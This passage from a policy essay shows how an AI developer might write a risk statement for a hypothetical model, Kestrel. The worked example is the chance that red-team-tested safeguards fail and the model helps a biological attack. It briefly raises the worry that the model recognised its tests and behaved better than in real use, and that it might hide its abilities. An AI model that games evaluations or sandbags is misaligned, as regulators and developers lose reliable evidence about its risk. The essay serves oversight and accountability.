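| A group gets useful help past the safeguards | 1 in 100 | 299 testers each tried for a week and failed, so 1 in 100 is the 95% upper bound |
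| The help lets the group make a weapon it could not have made without AI | 1 in 20 | A trial with novices, and expert judgement |
| The group then kills at least 1,000 people | 1 in 100 | Past attacks, and expert judgement |

Multiplying these gives 1 in 100,000. As in the earlier calculation, allowing for a 2% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, raises the total to about 1 in 4,800. The full statement could read:

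> This statement covers the public version of Kestrel, with its safeguards on, from 1 January to 31 December 2027. The harm is a biological attack, during that year or later, that kills at least 1,000 people and depends on help Kestrel gave during the year. We count such an attack even if another company's model could have given the same help. We put the chance of this at about 1 in 4,800. If our safety argument is sound, the chance is about 1 in 100,000, but we think there is a 2% chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and if it is, we put the chance of an attack at 1%. That 1% is little more than a guess. Using 0.1% instead would make the total about 1 in 34,000, and using 10% would make it about 1 in 500. We have low confidence in the total because, although we have moderate confidence in our tests of the safeguards, we have very little evidence about how many people will try to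 misuse Kestrel. Our main doubt is that Kestrel may have recognised our tests and behaved better than it would in real use. Our second is that real attackers may keep trying for much longer than a week, and our third is that we may have underestimated how many there are. One of our five outside reviewers puts the chance of a serious flaw at 10%, which would raise the total to about 1 in 1,000. Checking the identity of everyone who asks for laboratory help might halve the total, because it would still work if our other safeguards failed. We rejected it because it would shut out about 200,000 students and researchers who cannot easily prove who they are. Helen Marsh, our chief executive, accepted this risk on 1 December 2026. We will reopen the decision within seven days if anyone gets useful weapons help from Kestrel, if the safeguards stop running on any traffic, or if a test shows that Kestrel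 hides its abilities. This statement expires on 31 December 2027, or as soon as we change Kestrel in a way that could affect its answers about biology.

A regulator might well read this and insist on the identity checks. The weak statement gave no hint that the developer had considered them.

The developer's choice of which figure to report could also decide whether it may release Kestrel. If a government adopted the British limit of 1 in 10,000 for accidents that kill 1,000 people, 1 in 100,000 would pass and 1 in 4,800 would fail. A developer that reported only the 1 in 100,000 figure would appear to comply, although that figure holds only if the developer's argument is sound. Both figures would fail the Swiss limit by a wide margin.

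A witness from the company could tell a legislator:

> "We think there is about a 1 in 5,000 chance that a year of public use of this model leads to a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Our evidence is weak, and the chance could be anywhere from 1 in 34,000 to 1 in 500. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that our safety argument is wrong, and one of our five outside reviewers thinks such an error is five times as likely as we do."

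This version rounds 4,800 to 5,000. It leaves out the 1 in 100,000 figure because a headline writer would probably drop the condition attached to it. Legislators' staff who check the full statement will find the same estimate, range and dissent.

### Objections to the statement

A figure such as "1 in 4,800" can guide a decision even though the range around it is almost seventyfold. In the Kestrel example, the regulator can see from the range that better filters would barely change the total unless they also worked when the main argument failed, and that checking the argument should come first. The most common complaint about such figures is false precision, and "1 in 4,800" does look like a measurement. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line.

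For some risks, even a wide range would be made up. Nobody can split a lasting loss of human control into steps as well understood as those in the table. For such risks, the developer should write "we have no defensible estimate", describe the scenarios that worry it most, and complete the rest of the statement as usual. Ziosi and colleagues worry more broadly that safety cases suit mature technologies and may create a false sense of safety when a developer can't list the hazards. A low risk estimate could add to that false sense, so the developer should lead with the total that includes doubt about the argument.

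Companies that report numbers also have an incentive to cheat. If Kestrel's developer halved all four estimates in the table, the result would fall sixteenfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1.6 million. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking a different assessor about each stage of an attack, so that no assessor can steer the final answer, and having regulators check the results. In this example, though, halving the estimates would only move the total from about 1 in 4,800 to about 1 in 5,000. The developer would gain far more by claiming that the chance of a flawed argument is 0.2% instead of 2%, which would bring the total down to about 1 in 33,000. Outsiders should therefore set that figure, along with the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails.

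Company lawyers will worry more that victims of an attack could quote the paragraph about identity checks in court. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that American developers' duty of care already requires them to document their tests and risk decisions, so having no record could count against them too. A court might reject that argument, which relies partly on a voluntary federal framework. A legislature could reduce the uncertainty by requiring the statement from every developer and providing that an honest record of rejecting a safeguard does not by itself prove negligence. Courts could still decide that rejecting the safeguard was unreasonable.

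Publishing some doubts could also help attackers. A terrorist could benefit greatly from knowing which wording gets past Kestrel's filters, but would gain little from learning that each tester spent a week on it. The developer can give the regulator the full safety case and remove the dangerous details from the public version, while keeping every figure and the dissent. It should mark each gap and say whether the conclusion depends on what is missing. The developer might still label an embarrassing fact as dangerous, so the regulator should compare the two versions and have the power to restore anything removed without good reason.
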